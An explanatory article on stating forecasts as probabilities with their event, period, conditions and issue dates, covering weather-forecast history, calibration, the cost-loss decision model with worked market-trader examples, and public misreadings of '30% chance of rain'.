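# Communicating forecasts as probabilities with their conditions stated

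## What a forecast can say and what it can leave out

A forecast is a statement about something nobody can yet observe, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, how high a river will rise in spring, or what inflation will be next year. A forecaster can state only the prediction, or can also give its probability and the assumptions behind that probability. Meteorologists have been giving probabilities to the public the longest, and they developed much of the theory. Central banks, intelligence agencies, epidemic modellers and people who forecast progress in AI face the same choice.

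Some uncertainty in forecasts is unavoidable. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), a study that the US National Weather Service commissioned, lists the causes for weather: observations of the atmosphere have gaps and errors, computer models describe its physics imperfectly, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small initial errors can grow into large ones within days. The study's committee concluded that "no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty", but most forecasts that people read leave that description out.

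### One rain forecast in four wordings

Readers can't tell from a forecast of "rain tomorrow" whether the forecaster was nearly sure or thought rain was only slightly more likely than not. The forecaster has also decided for them how likely rain must be before the forecast changes from "dry" to "rain", without saying where that threshold lies. According to the National Research Council, the meteorologist Glenn Brier argued as early as 1944 for telling people how uncertain forecasts are, so that forecasters would not be making their decisions for them.

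"Rain is likely" conveys doubt but not how much, though forecasters sometimes have a number in mind. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, publishes a table in which "likely" means 60 to 70%, "chance" means 30 to 50% and "slight chance" means 20%. The table has no word of doubt from 80% upwards, so even a flat "rain" can mean a one-in-five chance of staying dry. Readers have to guess the number unless they know the table, which lets them recover it roughly. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* (2008) cites repeated findings that people attach different probabilities to the same word.

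A forecast of "70% chance of rain" lets readers start to decide for themselves whether to act, using a threshold that depends on the stakes. A builder whose fresh concrete would be ruined might cover it at 20%, while a commuter might not bother with an umbrella below 80%. But the forecast leaves out how much rain counts, and where and when it must fall. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* gives the American convention, which is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of water at any given point in the forecast area during the stated period. Many readers mistake the percentage for the share of the area or of the day that will have rain.

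The longest version is "70% chance of at least 1 mm at this station between 6:00 and 18:00, if the front keeps its present speed". The builder knows which hours the forecast covers and how much rain the forecaster means. One millimetre is about four times the American threshold of 0.01 inch, so the same weather might justify 70% for 1 mm and 80% for 0.01 inch. Two forecasters who published those numbers without their thresholds would seem to disagree. Because the condition is stated, the builder can also watch the front and look for a new forecast if it stalls overnight, when the 70% would no longer apply.

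Forecasts of quantities have the same problem as forecasts of events. NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, gives the example of a forecast low of 38°F, or a range of 35 to 41°F. Either may fairly summarize what the forecaster expects even if there is a 20% chance of 30°F or lower. A citrus grower who knew about that chance might protect the crop, but would not suspect it from the single value or from a range given without a probability.

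### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical forecast | A statement that an event will or will not happen, or a single value, with no probability | "The low tonight will be 38°F." |
| Probability forecast | The chance of a defined event, or a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome | "There is an 80% chance that the low will be between 33 and 43°F." |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Rain falls on about 70 of the 100 days for which the forecaster gave 70%. |
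| Base rate | How often the event happens in comparable cases; weather forecasters call it climatology | Rain fell here on 9 of the last 30 first days of May, or 30%. |
| Conditional forecast | A forecast of what happens if a stated assumption holds | "70% chance of rain if the front keeps its speed." |
| Unconditional forecast | A forecast that averages over all the ways the assumptions could turn out, weighted by their probabilities | "60% chance of rain, allowing for the front slowing down." |

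Meteorologists often write "deterministic" for categorical and "reliable" for calibrated.

The last two rows of the table are related by simple arithmetic. Suppose the forecaster gives the front an 80% chance of keeping its speed, and rain a 70% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it slows. The unconditional probability of rain is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. A builder who must decide tonight needs the 60%, while one who can wait until midnight to see whether the front has slowed will find the two conditional probabilities more useful.

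In a looser sense, every probability forecast is conditional, because it depends on what the forecaster knew. The American Meteorological Society uses "conditional" this way for a base rate that forecasters have refined with current information, such as the chance of rain in an El Niño year. El Niño is the recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific that shifts weather around the world. The forecaster already knows whether it is an El Niño year, whereas in a conditional forecast as the table defines it, the assumption may still fail.

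Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone who already knows the climate. Useful forecasts also move away from the base rate when the evidence warrants it. Forecasters call this property sharpness, and it is valuable only if the forecasts stay calibrated.

### What a probability means for an event that happens once

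Tomorrow comes once, and it will either rain or stay dry. It is fair to ask what 70% could describe.

A forecast probability can mean a frequency. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, explains in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a 20% chance of rain means rain on 20% of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions. Under this definition, two people with the same records will calculate the same number, but they must first decide which days are alike. Forecasters can count all May days, only those in El Niño years, or only those in El Niño years with a front to the west, and each narrower class leaves fewer cases to count. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it is severe for rare or unprecedented events.

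The other answer is that 70% expresses a degree of belief, or how sure the forecaster is. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed using bets to test that belief. Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at one third. That forecaster should be equally happy to take either side of a small bet at odds of two to one against rain. A degree of belief can apply to events with no history, which are hard to describe with frequencies, but it leaves open why the forecaster chose 30% over 25% or 35%.

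*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* responds to a blunter version of that complaint. Anyone can check the stated proportion of coloured balls in an urn by drawing a hundred, but a 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050 looks invented by comparison, and 45.11782% would look absurd. The essay replies that people already find it meaningful to say humanity "probably won't" land on Mars by then, which is also a judgement of probability, only a vaguer one. The statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further in a passage reproduced in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025). He argues that any numerical probability, including a weather forecast, is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances there is no true value for the forecaster to estimate.

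Someone with concrete to pour can leave this dispute open, because a track record brings the two readings together. Wilks sets out how Epstein showed it. Suppose a forecaster states a probability s, and a reader trusts that number as much as L past cases would justify. The reader then learns that on n earlier occasions when the forecaster gave s, the event happened r times. The reader's best estimate becomes

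(L × s + r) / (L + n).

Before seeing any results, Epstein put L at about 10 for the new official rain probabilities, which gives the forecast the same weight as 10 days of observations. A reader with that much trust who hears "70%" starts with an estimate of 0.70. If it rained on only 60 of the last 100 days with a 70% forecast, the estimate falls to (7 + 60) / 110, or about 0.61. After a thousand such forecasts and 600 wet days, it is 0.601, almost the same as the observed frequency of rain. That frequency is calculated from days with the same forecast probability, so the days don't have to be identical. If it had rained on 70% of those days, the reader could take "70%" at face value, whatever the forecaster meant by it.

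Records are ample for American rain forecasts, with Wilks citing a sample of about 12,000 from half a year in 1980, but thin for Mars landings. A forecaster may have a good record on questions that resolved within a year, but extending that trust to 2050 takes a further judgement. That is a reason to be cautious about a probability for 2050, but not to prefer "probably won't", which has the same weakness and is harder to check. The National Research Council also describes a third reading of probability, in which physical laws fix a true probability for every event. It concluded that estimating and communicating uncertainty does not depend on choosing among these readings.

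### A short history of public probabilities

Early public weather forecasts were expressed as probabilities, but this practice later largely disappeared. Cleveland Abbe, who issued the first official American forecasts in 1871, headed them "Probabilities" and earned the nickname "Old Probabilities". He expressed the probabilities in words, with phrases like "it is probable that". By 1889 the official term was "forecasts". As meteorology became more exact, forecasters increasingly published single predictions, and the success of computer models from the 1950s strengthened the habit.

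A few people kept arguing that forecasts should express uncertainty in numbers. The Australian meteorologist W. E. Cooke devised a numerical scale of confidence in 1906, and *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traces parts of the case for quantifying uncertainty to before then. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck of the US Weather Bureau described what may be the first recognisably modern probability forecast, which gave a numerical probability for a clearly defined event. Trials followed in the mid-1950s, and the Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965.

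In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) observed that public forecasts gave probabilities only for rain and stated every other quantity categorically, although those quantities were uncertain too. They also tested an alternative for temperature, described in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), in which forecasters gave a range and their degree of belief that the temperature would fall inside it. More than thirty years later, the National Research Council found that the Weather Service's seven-day forecasts still gave single values for nearly everything except rain, and that local television stations were competing to show single values as far as two weeks ahead.

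The forecasting method had changed by then. Epstein in 1969 and Cecil Leith in 1974 had proposed running a forecast model many times, a technique called ensemble forecasting, but computers were too slow for routine use until the early 1990s. Nobody knows the exact present state of the atmosphere, so forecasters start each run from a slightly different state that is consistent with the observations. Some centres also vary the model's assumptions. The share of runs that produce an outcome gives its raw probability, so if 35 of 50 runs produce at least 1 mm of precipitation at the station, that probability is 70%. Centres that had computed a single answer could now get a probability for almost any quantity in the model.

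An ensemble does not capture every source of error, so forecasters usually correct the probabilities from its raw count against past results. The ensemble's spread can also understate the uncertainty. In October 2026 the World Meteorological Organization's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) combined several forecasting systems to predict a Pacific warming of about 3.8°C, and took the generally narrow spread among them as a sign of high confidence. That inference is reasonable when the systems have a good record, but an error common to all of them would leave the spread just as narrow.

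### The parts of a complete forecast

Allan Murphy, the American meteorologist behind much of this work, argued that forecasts gain value by influencing what people decide. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from his line that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished value from quality, the match between forecasts and what then happens, and from consistency, the match between forecasts and what the forecaster thinks. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain but writes "rain" fails on consistency, whether or not it rains. Even an excellent forecast has no value, in this sense, to a farmer who will harvest on Tuesday regardless of the forecast.

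Murphy's point implies that a forecast should include whatever could change a reader's decision. A school superintendent deciding whether to close for snow needs to know how likely the snow is to get deep enough to stop the buses, and cannot work that out from the most likely depth alone. The longest version of the rain forecast includes most of what a reader needs, but not when it was issued, so someone who finds it on a noticeboard cannot tell whether it is an hour or a day old. A complete forecast therefore has six parts. The right-hand column below gives examples from the April issue of the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the US National Weather Service.

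| Part | Rain forecast | El Niño forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At least 1 mm of rain | A very strong El Niño: Niño-3.4 temperature index at +2.0°C or more |
| Place and period | This station, 6:00 to 18:00 tomorrow | A fixed area of the equatorial Pacific, the coming northern winter |
| Probability | 70% | 1 in 4 |
| Conditions | The front keeps its present speed | Depends largely on westerly wind anomalies continuing through the summer |
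| Date of issue | Today, 20:00 | 9 April 2026 |
| Date of next update | Tomorrow, 5:00 | 14 May 2026 |

The 70% applies only if the front keeps its speed, while the 1 in 4 is unconditional because it already allows for the chance that the winds would not continue. The forecasters wrote that their continuation was "not assured" and named the winds so that readers would know what could change the number. They did not publish the chance of a very strong El Niño if the winds did continue, which would have been higher.

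The dates are the easiest part of a forecast to leave out. On 8 October 2026, the Climate Prediction Center gave an 83% chance that the El Niño would be stronger in October to December than any since 1950. On 12 November, the Center lowered that chance to about 60%, although the Pacific had warmed further. Anyone planning around a record El Niño needs the date of issue to see that the 83% figure is out of date, and the date of the next update, 10 December, to know when to check again.

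## How probability and stakes together decide when to act

A builder with fresh concrete and a commuter with an umbrella can both be right to act at different chances of rain, because rain would do them different amounts of harm. Meteorologists work out the chance at which each should act with the cost-loss model, which reduces a decision to the cost of protection and the loss it would prevent. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström.

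### From costs and losses to a threshold

Suppose that rain would spoil $100 worth of goods on an open market stall, and that the trader can hire a cover for $30 a day. The cover costs $30 whatever the weather. Without it, the trader loses $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. To compare the two choices, take only the days on which the forecaster gives the same probability of rain, p. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a fraction p of those days. With C for the cost of the cover and L for the loss, the average expense per day is:

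- with the cover: C
- without the cover: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

The cover is the cheaper choice when C < pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

protect when p > C/L.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. For this trader it is 30/100, so the decision threshold is a 30% chance of rain. At exactly 30%, both choices cost $30 a day on average. A trader whose cover cost more than $100 would never hire it.

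The forecaster supplies p and the trader supplies C/L, so the forecaster doesn't have to know what the goods are worth. Richardson reports a complaint that probabilities are no use to people who must make hard yes/no decisions. Under this rule, the trader still makes a yes/no decision, using their own C/L as the threshold for p.

### Four traders over 100 days

Now suppose the market has four traders. Each would lose $100 of goods if it rained on an uncovered stall, but because their stalls differ, a day's cover costs them $5, $30, $60 and $95. Over 100 days, the forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 50 days, 40% on 30 days and 90% on 20 days. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the 10% days, 12 of the 40% days and 18 of the 90% days, or 35 days in all.

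The forecaster could instead publish a categorical forecast of "rain" when the probability is above 50% and "dry" otherwise. The traders would then hear "rain" on 20 days, and 17 of the 80 "dry" days would turn out wet. The trader with the $30 cover would spend $600 on covers and lose $1,700 on those 17 days, for a total of $2,300. With the probabilities, the same trader would also hire the cover on the 40% days, spending $1,500 on 50 days of cover and losing $500 on the five wet days among the 10% days, for a total of $2,000.

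| Cost of cover | Decision threshold | Categorical forecast | Probability forecast | Base rate only | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5% | $1,800 | $500 | $500 | $175 |
| $30 | 30% | $2,300 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,050 |
| $60 | 60% | $2,900 | $2,900 | $3,500 | $2,100 |
| $95 | 95% | $3,600 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,325 |

The "base rate only" column is for traders who see no forecast but know that it rains on 35% of days. By the same rule, they would hire the cover every day if it costs less than $35 and never if it costs more. With a perfect forecast, they would hire it on exactly the 35 wet days.

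The trader who can hire a cover for $5 should do so even when the chance of rain is only 10%, and so should hire it every day. Knowing the base rate leads to the same decision, so the probabilities add nothing here. But a trader who trusts the categorical forecast pays $1,300 more than one who ignores forecasts altogether, because a $5 cover is worth hiring even on days forecast as "dry". The trader whose cover costs $95 shouldn't hire it even when the chance of rain is 90%, yet following the categorical forecast means spending $1,900 on covers to save $1,800 of goods.

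Of the traders, only the one whose cover costs $60 does equally well with either forecast. So would anyone whose cover costs between $40 and $90, because they would all hire it on the 90% days and no others. Anyone whose cover costs less than about $21 or more than $90 would do better with the base rate than with the categorical forecast.

### The threshold inside a yes/no forecast

The forecaster could move the cut-off, but no single cut-off suits all four traders. If "rain" meant any probability above 30%, the trader with the $30 cover would spend $2,000, the same as with the probabilities, and the trader with the $5 cover would spend $750 instead of $1,800. But the trader with the $60 cover would spend $3,500 instead of $2,900, and the trader with the $95 cover would spend $5,250 instead of $3,600. A yes/no forecast is as good as a probability for one person's decision if the forecaster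 knows that person's cost-loss ratio and uses it as the cut-off. A private consultant can do roughly this for a client, but a public forecaster has too many clients.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that forecasters who leave out the probability implicitly assume something about their users' cost-loss ratios. Official warnings contain such assumptions too. According to Grumm, in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, the US National Weather Service's winter watches correspond to a chance of about 50%, and its advisories and warnings to about 80%. Roulston and Smith give 60% as the threshold for the UK Met Office's early warnings of severe weather. They consider this high because cost-loss ratios for severe weather are often low, though it may be easier to justify if people stop heeding warnings after false alarms.

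### Why the result holds for other stakes

The example uses convenient numbers, but in 1977 Murphy showed for the general cost-loss case that perfectly calibrated probability forecasts are worth more than categorical forecasts or the base rate at every cost-loss ratio. The table has ties because its forecaster uses only three probabilities. If some days had a 55% chance of rain, the categorical forecast for them would be "rain", and the trader with the $60 cover would save money by knowing the probability and going without it.

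In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell published a theorem that extends the argument beyond choices between two actions. If message B can be produced from message A by throwing away detail or adding random noise, then anyone who uses the messages sensibly will do at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever the decision and the stakes. Conversely, if A serves every possible decision-maker at least as well as B, then B can be produced from A in this way.

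A yes/no forecast contains less information than a probability. A trader who knows that the chance of rain is 40% can work out that the yes/no forecast would have been "dry", but a trader told only "dry" can't recover the 40%. The first trader can therefore always make the same decisions as the second, and can depart from them when the stakes make that worthwhile.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to farmers deciding when to plant, as part of work on a forecasting programme in India. Its Proposition 1 is that if forecasts are calibrated, each farmer is at least as well off in expectation with the probabilities as with a yes/no message made from them. This holds for any number of options and any attitude to risk. If there is a 30% chance that the first rains will be followed by a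 damaging dry spell, a family that lives entirely off its crop may wait, while a neighbour with a job in town plants. A yes/no message such as "The monsoon is not expected yet" would give both of them the same answer.

"In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes, so a farmer can still have a bad year. The proposition also requires farmers to understand the probabilities, and Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's decision doesn't change another's payoff. That assumption could fail if, for instance, enough farmers planted early to lower the price at harvest.

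Proposition 1 only compares two ways of passing on the same information. It doesn't guarantee that a forecast is better than what the farmer already knows. For one part of India, past onset dates put the chance of the monsoon starting in the week after 26 June at 9%. If it hasn't started by 26 June, a farmer should use only the years in which it was that late, and Aitken and colleagues calculate that the chance is then 42%. A farmer who relied on the 9% would be ignoring the fact that the monsoon hadn't started yet. For farmers who adopt a forecast's probabilities as their own, Aitken and colleagues therefore require the forecast to be calibrated and to include the information that the farmers believe they share with the forecaster.

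### When the probabilities are wrong

Murphy's result can fail when the probabilities are unreliable, and some users can then do better with the base rate or a categorical forecast. Suppose the forecaster in the market example gives 2% instead of 10% on the 50 quietest days, but it still rains on five of them. The trader with the $5 cover leaves the goods uncovered on those days and spends $750 over the whole period, compared with $500 using the base rate. The other three traders make the same decisions as before, so the error costs them nothing.

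So an error in the probability matters only if it moves the forecast across someone's threshold. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a high forecast leads a user to act and a low one doesn't, following the high forecast costs L × (C/L − p) more on average, where p is the true probability. A negative result is a saving. For the trader with the $5 cover on a day with a true 10% chance of rain, the result is 100 × (0.05 − 0.10), or −$5, so acting saves an average of $5 a day. Over 50 days, that gives the $250 difference.

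This helps to explain why Murphy found that probabilities kept their advantage for most, if not all, cost-loss ratios even when the forecasts, whether invented or real, were moderately unreliable.

Gerlee and colleagues found more problems with flu forecasts. They took forecasts from FluSight, a challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and imagined a health agency deciding each autumn whether to prepare for a severe season. They compared using each model's forecast with using the historical base rate of 32%. Of the six models that researchers had combined into an ensemble, four did much worse than the base rate for agencies with low cost-loss ratios, and better at higher ratios. One of the other two was worse at most ratios, and the other was mostly better. A model's usual accuracy score did not reliably indicate how valuable it would be. The record is very short,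 though. The published details for the best model cover seven seasons, only one of them severe, and with so few cases a single badly missed season can ruin a model's results at low ratios.

Forecasters can often correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them from past results, here from 2% to 10%. Richardson recommends doing this before publishing, so that users can apply their own thresholds to the published numbers. The correction needs a decent number of past cases, which weather forecasters have and flu forecasters mostly don't.

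### What real forecasts would have saved

Meteorologists put the value of a forecast on a common scale to compare users with very different budgets. A value of 0 means the user does no better than with the base rate, and 1 means the user saves as much as with a perfect forecast. In the market example, the trader with the $30 cover gets a value of 0.51 from the probabilities and 0.36 from the categorical forecast. For the trader with the $5 cover, the categorical forecast has a value of −4, because following it wastes four times as much money as a perfect forecast would save.

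Palmer and Richardson used this scale for forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs both an ensemble and a single, more detailed forecast. They evaluated forecasts, made four and six days ahead, of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day over Europe in summer 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost-loss ratio. For users with low or high ratios, the single forecast was no better than the base rate. Adding a spread of typical past errors turns the single forecast into a probability forecast and makes it more valuable, but the ensemble was still more valuable in the medium range.

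In Richardson's earlier comparison, single forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, gave users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from them. The ensemble's results are slightly overstated because they assume that each user picks the best probability threshold for that winter, but with calibrated forecasts the best threshold is C/L.

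Many real users seem to have low ratios. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. All are below the 0.2 at which the single rain forecast became useful. The range of ratios where single forecasts are most valuable is lower for rarer events, so they may still be useful to some of these people. But the estimates suggest that a cut-off near 50% would suit few of them.

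In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting for Winter Road Maintenance*, Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues studied ice on a mountain section of Interstate 90 in Washington State over two winters. They put the cost of treating the road at $100,000 a day and the loss from an icy closure at $1 million, so the threshold for treating it was a 10% chance of ice. They calculated what different ways of deciding would have cost over 275 days, 103 of them icy. They had no direct observations of the road surface, so they counted a day as icy if any of ten weather stations recorded precipitation at or below freezing.

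| Basis for the decision | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Single weather forecast | $46.0 million |
| Same forecast, corrected for bias | $45.9 million |
| Eight-run ensemble, uncorrected | $31.1 million |
| Treating the road every day | $27.5 million |
| Statistical probability forecast | $23.2 million |

Correcting the single forecast's bias hardly helped, so most of the saving came from having probabilities. But using the uncorrected ensemble was worse than treating the road every day, a real-weather example of Murphy's exception. The ensemble's runs were too similar, and Berrocal and colleagues found its probabilities unreliable. With eight runs, it also couldn't give any probability between zero and 12.5%, and the threshold for treating the road was 10%.

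Base rates can mislead as well. Ice had formed on only 7% of occasions in the winter before the test. A road manager who relied on that number would never have treated the road, and the 103 icy days would have cost $103 million.

Grumm describes a decision with a far lower threshold. In December 2008, forecasters expected 3 to 5 inches of snow overnight in central Pennsylvania. For one institution, snow on its roads and car parks could force a closure costing over $1 million, while overtime to clear it would cost $3,000 to $4,000. The cost-loss ratio was about 0.004, which put the threshold for acting at about 0.4%. Grumm puts the chance of more than 3 inches at roughly 40% if all the precipitation fell as snow. Some models predicted rain or freezing rain for part of the night, so the unconditional probability was lower. But even with only a 2% chance that everything fell as snow, the probability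 of more than 3 inches would have been at least 0.8%, twice the threshold.

About an inch fell. The forecaster felt the forecast had failed, but Grumm argues that it was a good one for this user. One closure would cost the institution as much as 250 unnecessary nights of overtime. Similarly, Aitken and colleagues point out that if forecasters give an 80% chance of a regional flood and no flood comes, even an enormous field trial that season will record only what the farmers spent on precautions.

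### Partial protection, risk aversion and losses without a price

The basic model has two actions, one of which prevents the whole loss. Richardson shows that the same reasoning works when protection is incomplete. The threshold becomes the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. If a $30 cover saves only $60 of the $100 of goods, the trader should hire it when the probability is above 30/60, or 50%, so it is no longer worth hiring on a 40% day.

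Many decisions also have more than two options. Suppose the trader can buy a plastic sheet for $4 that saves half the goods, or hire the full cover for $30. Doing nothing costs 100p dollars on average, the sheet costs 4 + 50p and the cover costs 30. The sheet is the best choice when the probability is between 8% and 52%, and the full cover is best above that. Over the 100 days the trader would now spend $1,770 instead of $2,000. The trader now has two thresholds, so a single yes/no forecast fits even less well. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to value forecasts for more varied decisions like these and applies it to river flow.

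Under the basic model, a 10% chance of losing $100 is also equivalent to a certain loss of $10. That makes sense for a large company that faces the same choice every week, but less sense for someone who could lose everything in a day. Suppose the $100 is all that a trader owns, and the cover costs $15. A common way to model risk aversion is to value wealth by its square root, so that each further dollar matters less. The trader values keeping everything at 10, having $85 left after paying for the cover at about 9.2, and having nothing at 0. If the probability of loss is p, going without cover is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 9.2 once p exceeds about 8%, compared with a threshold of 15% under the basic rule. When the chance of loss is 10%, this trader would hire the cover, while a large company with the same costs would not.

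Risk aversion therefore lowers the threshold for acting, and it gives people a reason to care about small probabilities. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, argue that decision-makers in real emergencies are rarely indifferent to risk. They found that a forecast's value to a risk-averse flood manager depended closely on how reliable it was for the highest river flows. Risk aversion also makes it harder to judge a forecast by how much money people make. Aitken and colleagues prove that a forecast can make risk-averse farmers better off while lowering their expected income, for instance by prompting them to buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. They suggest looking instead at whether farmers changed their decisions.

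A governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city has to weigh the disruption against people's lives, which have no obvious price. One approach is to put a price on the harm anyway. Calvo, in *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?*, describes a study led by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that valued hurricane forecasts by counting injuries, evacuations and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. They put the average cost of an injury at $133,066, and the savings from forecasts at between about $200,000 per storm for smaller military bases and more than $70 million for larger ones.

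Richardson's method needs no prices. The governor compares evacuating for certain with staying put and accepting some chance of the disaster, and that chance is varied until the two options seem equally bad. The chance at that point is the governor's decision threshold, and it already includes any aversion to risk. The judgement is still hard, and two governors may set different thresholds, but it stays with the person accountable for the decision.

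A rough threshold is often enough. Estimates of the loss from closing Interstate 90 range from $1 million to $18 million a day, which puts the threshold between about 0.6% and 10%. A 20% chance of ice is above that whole range, so every estimate leads to the same decision. Gerlee and colleagues think that nobody can calculate an exact cost-loss ratio for a severe flu season, but that health agencies could estimate the costs and losses. More precision is worth the effort mainly when the forecast is close to the threshold.

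### Deciding now or waiting for the next forecast

The decisions described so far each use a single forecast, but another is usually coming, and waiting for it may be better than either protecting now or taking the risk. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to an organizer who can cancel a Saturday event on Thursday or pay more to cancel it on Friday.

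The market trader could face the same choice. Suppose a cover for Saturday costs $30 if the trader books it on Thursday and $50 on Friday. On Thursday the chance of rain is 40%, which is above the 30% threshold, so the basic rule is to book. But the trader also knows that by Friday the forecast will have moved to either 90% or 10%. Friday's forecast must average 40%, because a good forecaster who expected any other average would already have changed Thursday's forecast. The chance of a move to 90% is therefore 37.5%, since 0.375 × 90% + 0.625 × 10% = 40%.

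If the trader waits, there is a 37.5% chance of having to book at Friday's price of $50, which adds $18.75 to the average cost. There is a 62.5% chance of not booking and facing a 10% risk of losing $100, which adds $6.25. Waiting therefore costs $25 on average, less than the $30 for booking on Thursday. If Friday's price were $70, waiting would cost $32.50 on average, and the trader should book on Thursday.

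In general, it is better to act now when

C₂ < p′ × C₁ + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L.

Here C₂ is the cost of acting now and C₁ the cost of acting after the next forecast. The term p′ is the chance that the next forecast will be high enough to justify acting then, and p̂ is the chance of the event if that forecast isn't high enough. If acting later costs no more than acting now, there is no reason to act before the next forecast.

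The trader can't work out p′ and p̂ from the current probability of 40% alone. They would also need to know how much forecasts tend to change between Thursday and Friday. If Friday's forecast were certain to be 40% again, waiting would only make the cover more expensive. Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on real temperature forecasts. Overall, it led to better decisions than three simpler rules, although the best of those did better in some settings.

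Deciding when to prepare for a hurricane is especially hard because preparations are expensive and take days. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, compared planners who apply the basic rule afresh to each forecast with planners who also allow for the better forecasts to come. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, allowing for later forecasts saved up to 8%. Shortening the preparations can also help. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, examined US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that in some regions, planners who need 48 to 72 hours' notice could reduce their false alarm rate by more than 10% for every six hours they cut from their preparation time.

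People can start preparing while they wait for a better forecast. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe a planner who starts positioning resources several days before a hurricane's landfall, knowing that the next forecast may force a costly change of plan. The value of today's forecast to her depends partly on how much later forecasts will improve. In their conference talk *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022) argued that forecasters should consider publishing how much their forecasts tend to change, which they can calculate from old forecasts. Publishing this with the date of the next update would help people judge whether to wait for it.

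## Defining the event and giving its chance as a number

A forecaster has to define the event, including its place, period and size, before deciding how to express its chance. Suppose a trader knows the decision threshold for hiring a cover and hears that there is a 40% chance of rain. If the forecaster means a few drops somewhere in the county and the trader means a soaking on the market square, the trader will compare that threshold with the chance of the wrong event.

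### What people take a 30% chance of rain to mean

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005). They asked whether the forecast in the title means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Share choosing "30% of days" |
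|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | About two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Between a fifth and a third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Between a fifth and a third |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Between a fifth and a third |
| Athens | 108 | None | Between a fifth and a third |

In the four European cities, respondents most often chose "30% of the time" and most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the worst of the three. About a quarter of New Yorkers also chose "30% of the time". When respondents explained the forecast in their own words, some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others that the percentage gave the amount of rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the right answer with "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

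People who had been exposed to such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the right meaning, but the ranking of the four European cities did not match how long their media had carried the forecasts. Some official explanations made matters worse. The Dutch weather service described a chance of 30 to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places", which confuses how likely the rain is with how much of the country it will cover. The website of Sirmione, an Italian lakeside town, warned readers not to interpret the percentage as a share of the time or area, but then explained 70% as the chance of rain "somewhere in this region", whereas the American convention gives the chance at any given point.

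The chance of rain somewhere in an area can be much higher than the chance at a given point. Suppose a forecaster is sure that scattered showers will wet 30% of a county but can't tell which 30%. Each garden has a 30% chance of rain, while rain somewhere in the county is certain. Suppose instead that a front has a 30% chance of soaking the whole county and will otherwise miss it. Each garden again has a 30% chance of rain, but the chance of rain somewhere in the county is now also 30%. Reading 30% as the share of the county that will get wet is correct only for the showers.

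Murphy and colleagues had found this confusion in 1980, when they surveyed 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% chose the chance of rain at a given point, and 56% chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Murphy concluded that people understood the probability but not the event. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people also need to know which class of days the percentage refers to. A forecaster can easily state both the event and the class of days.

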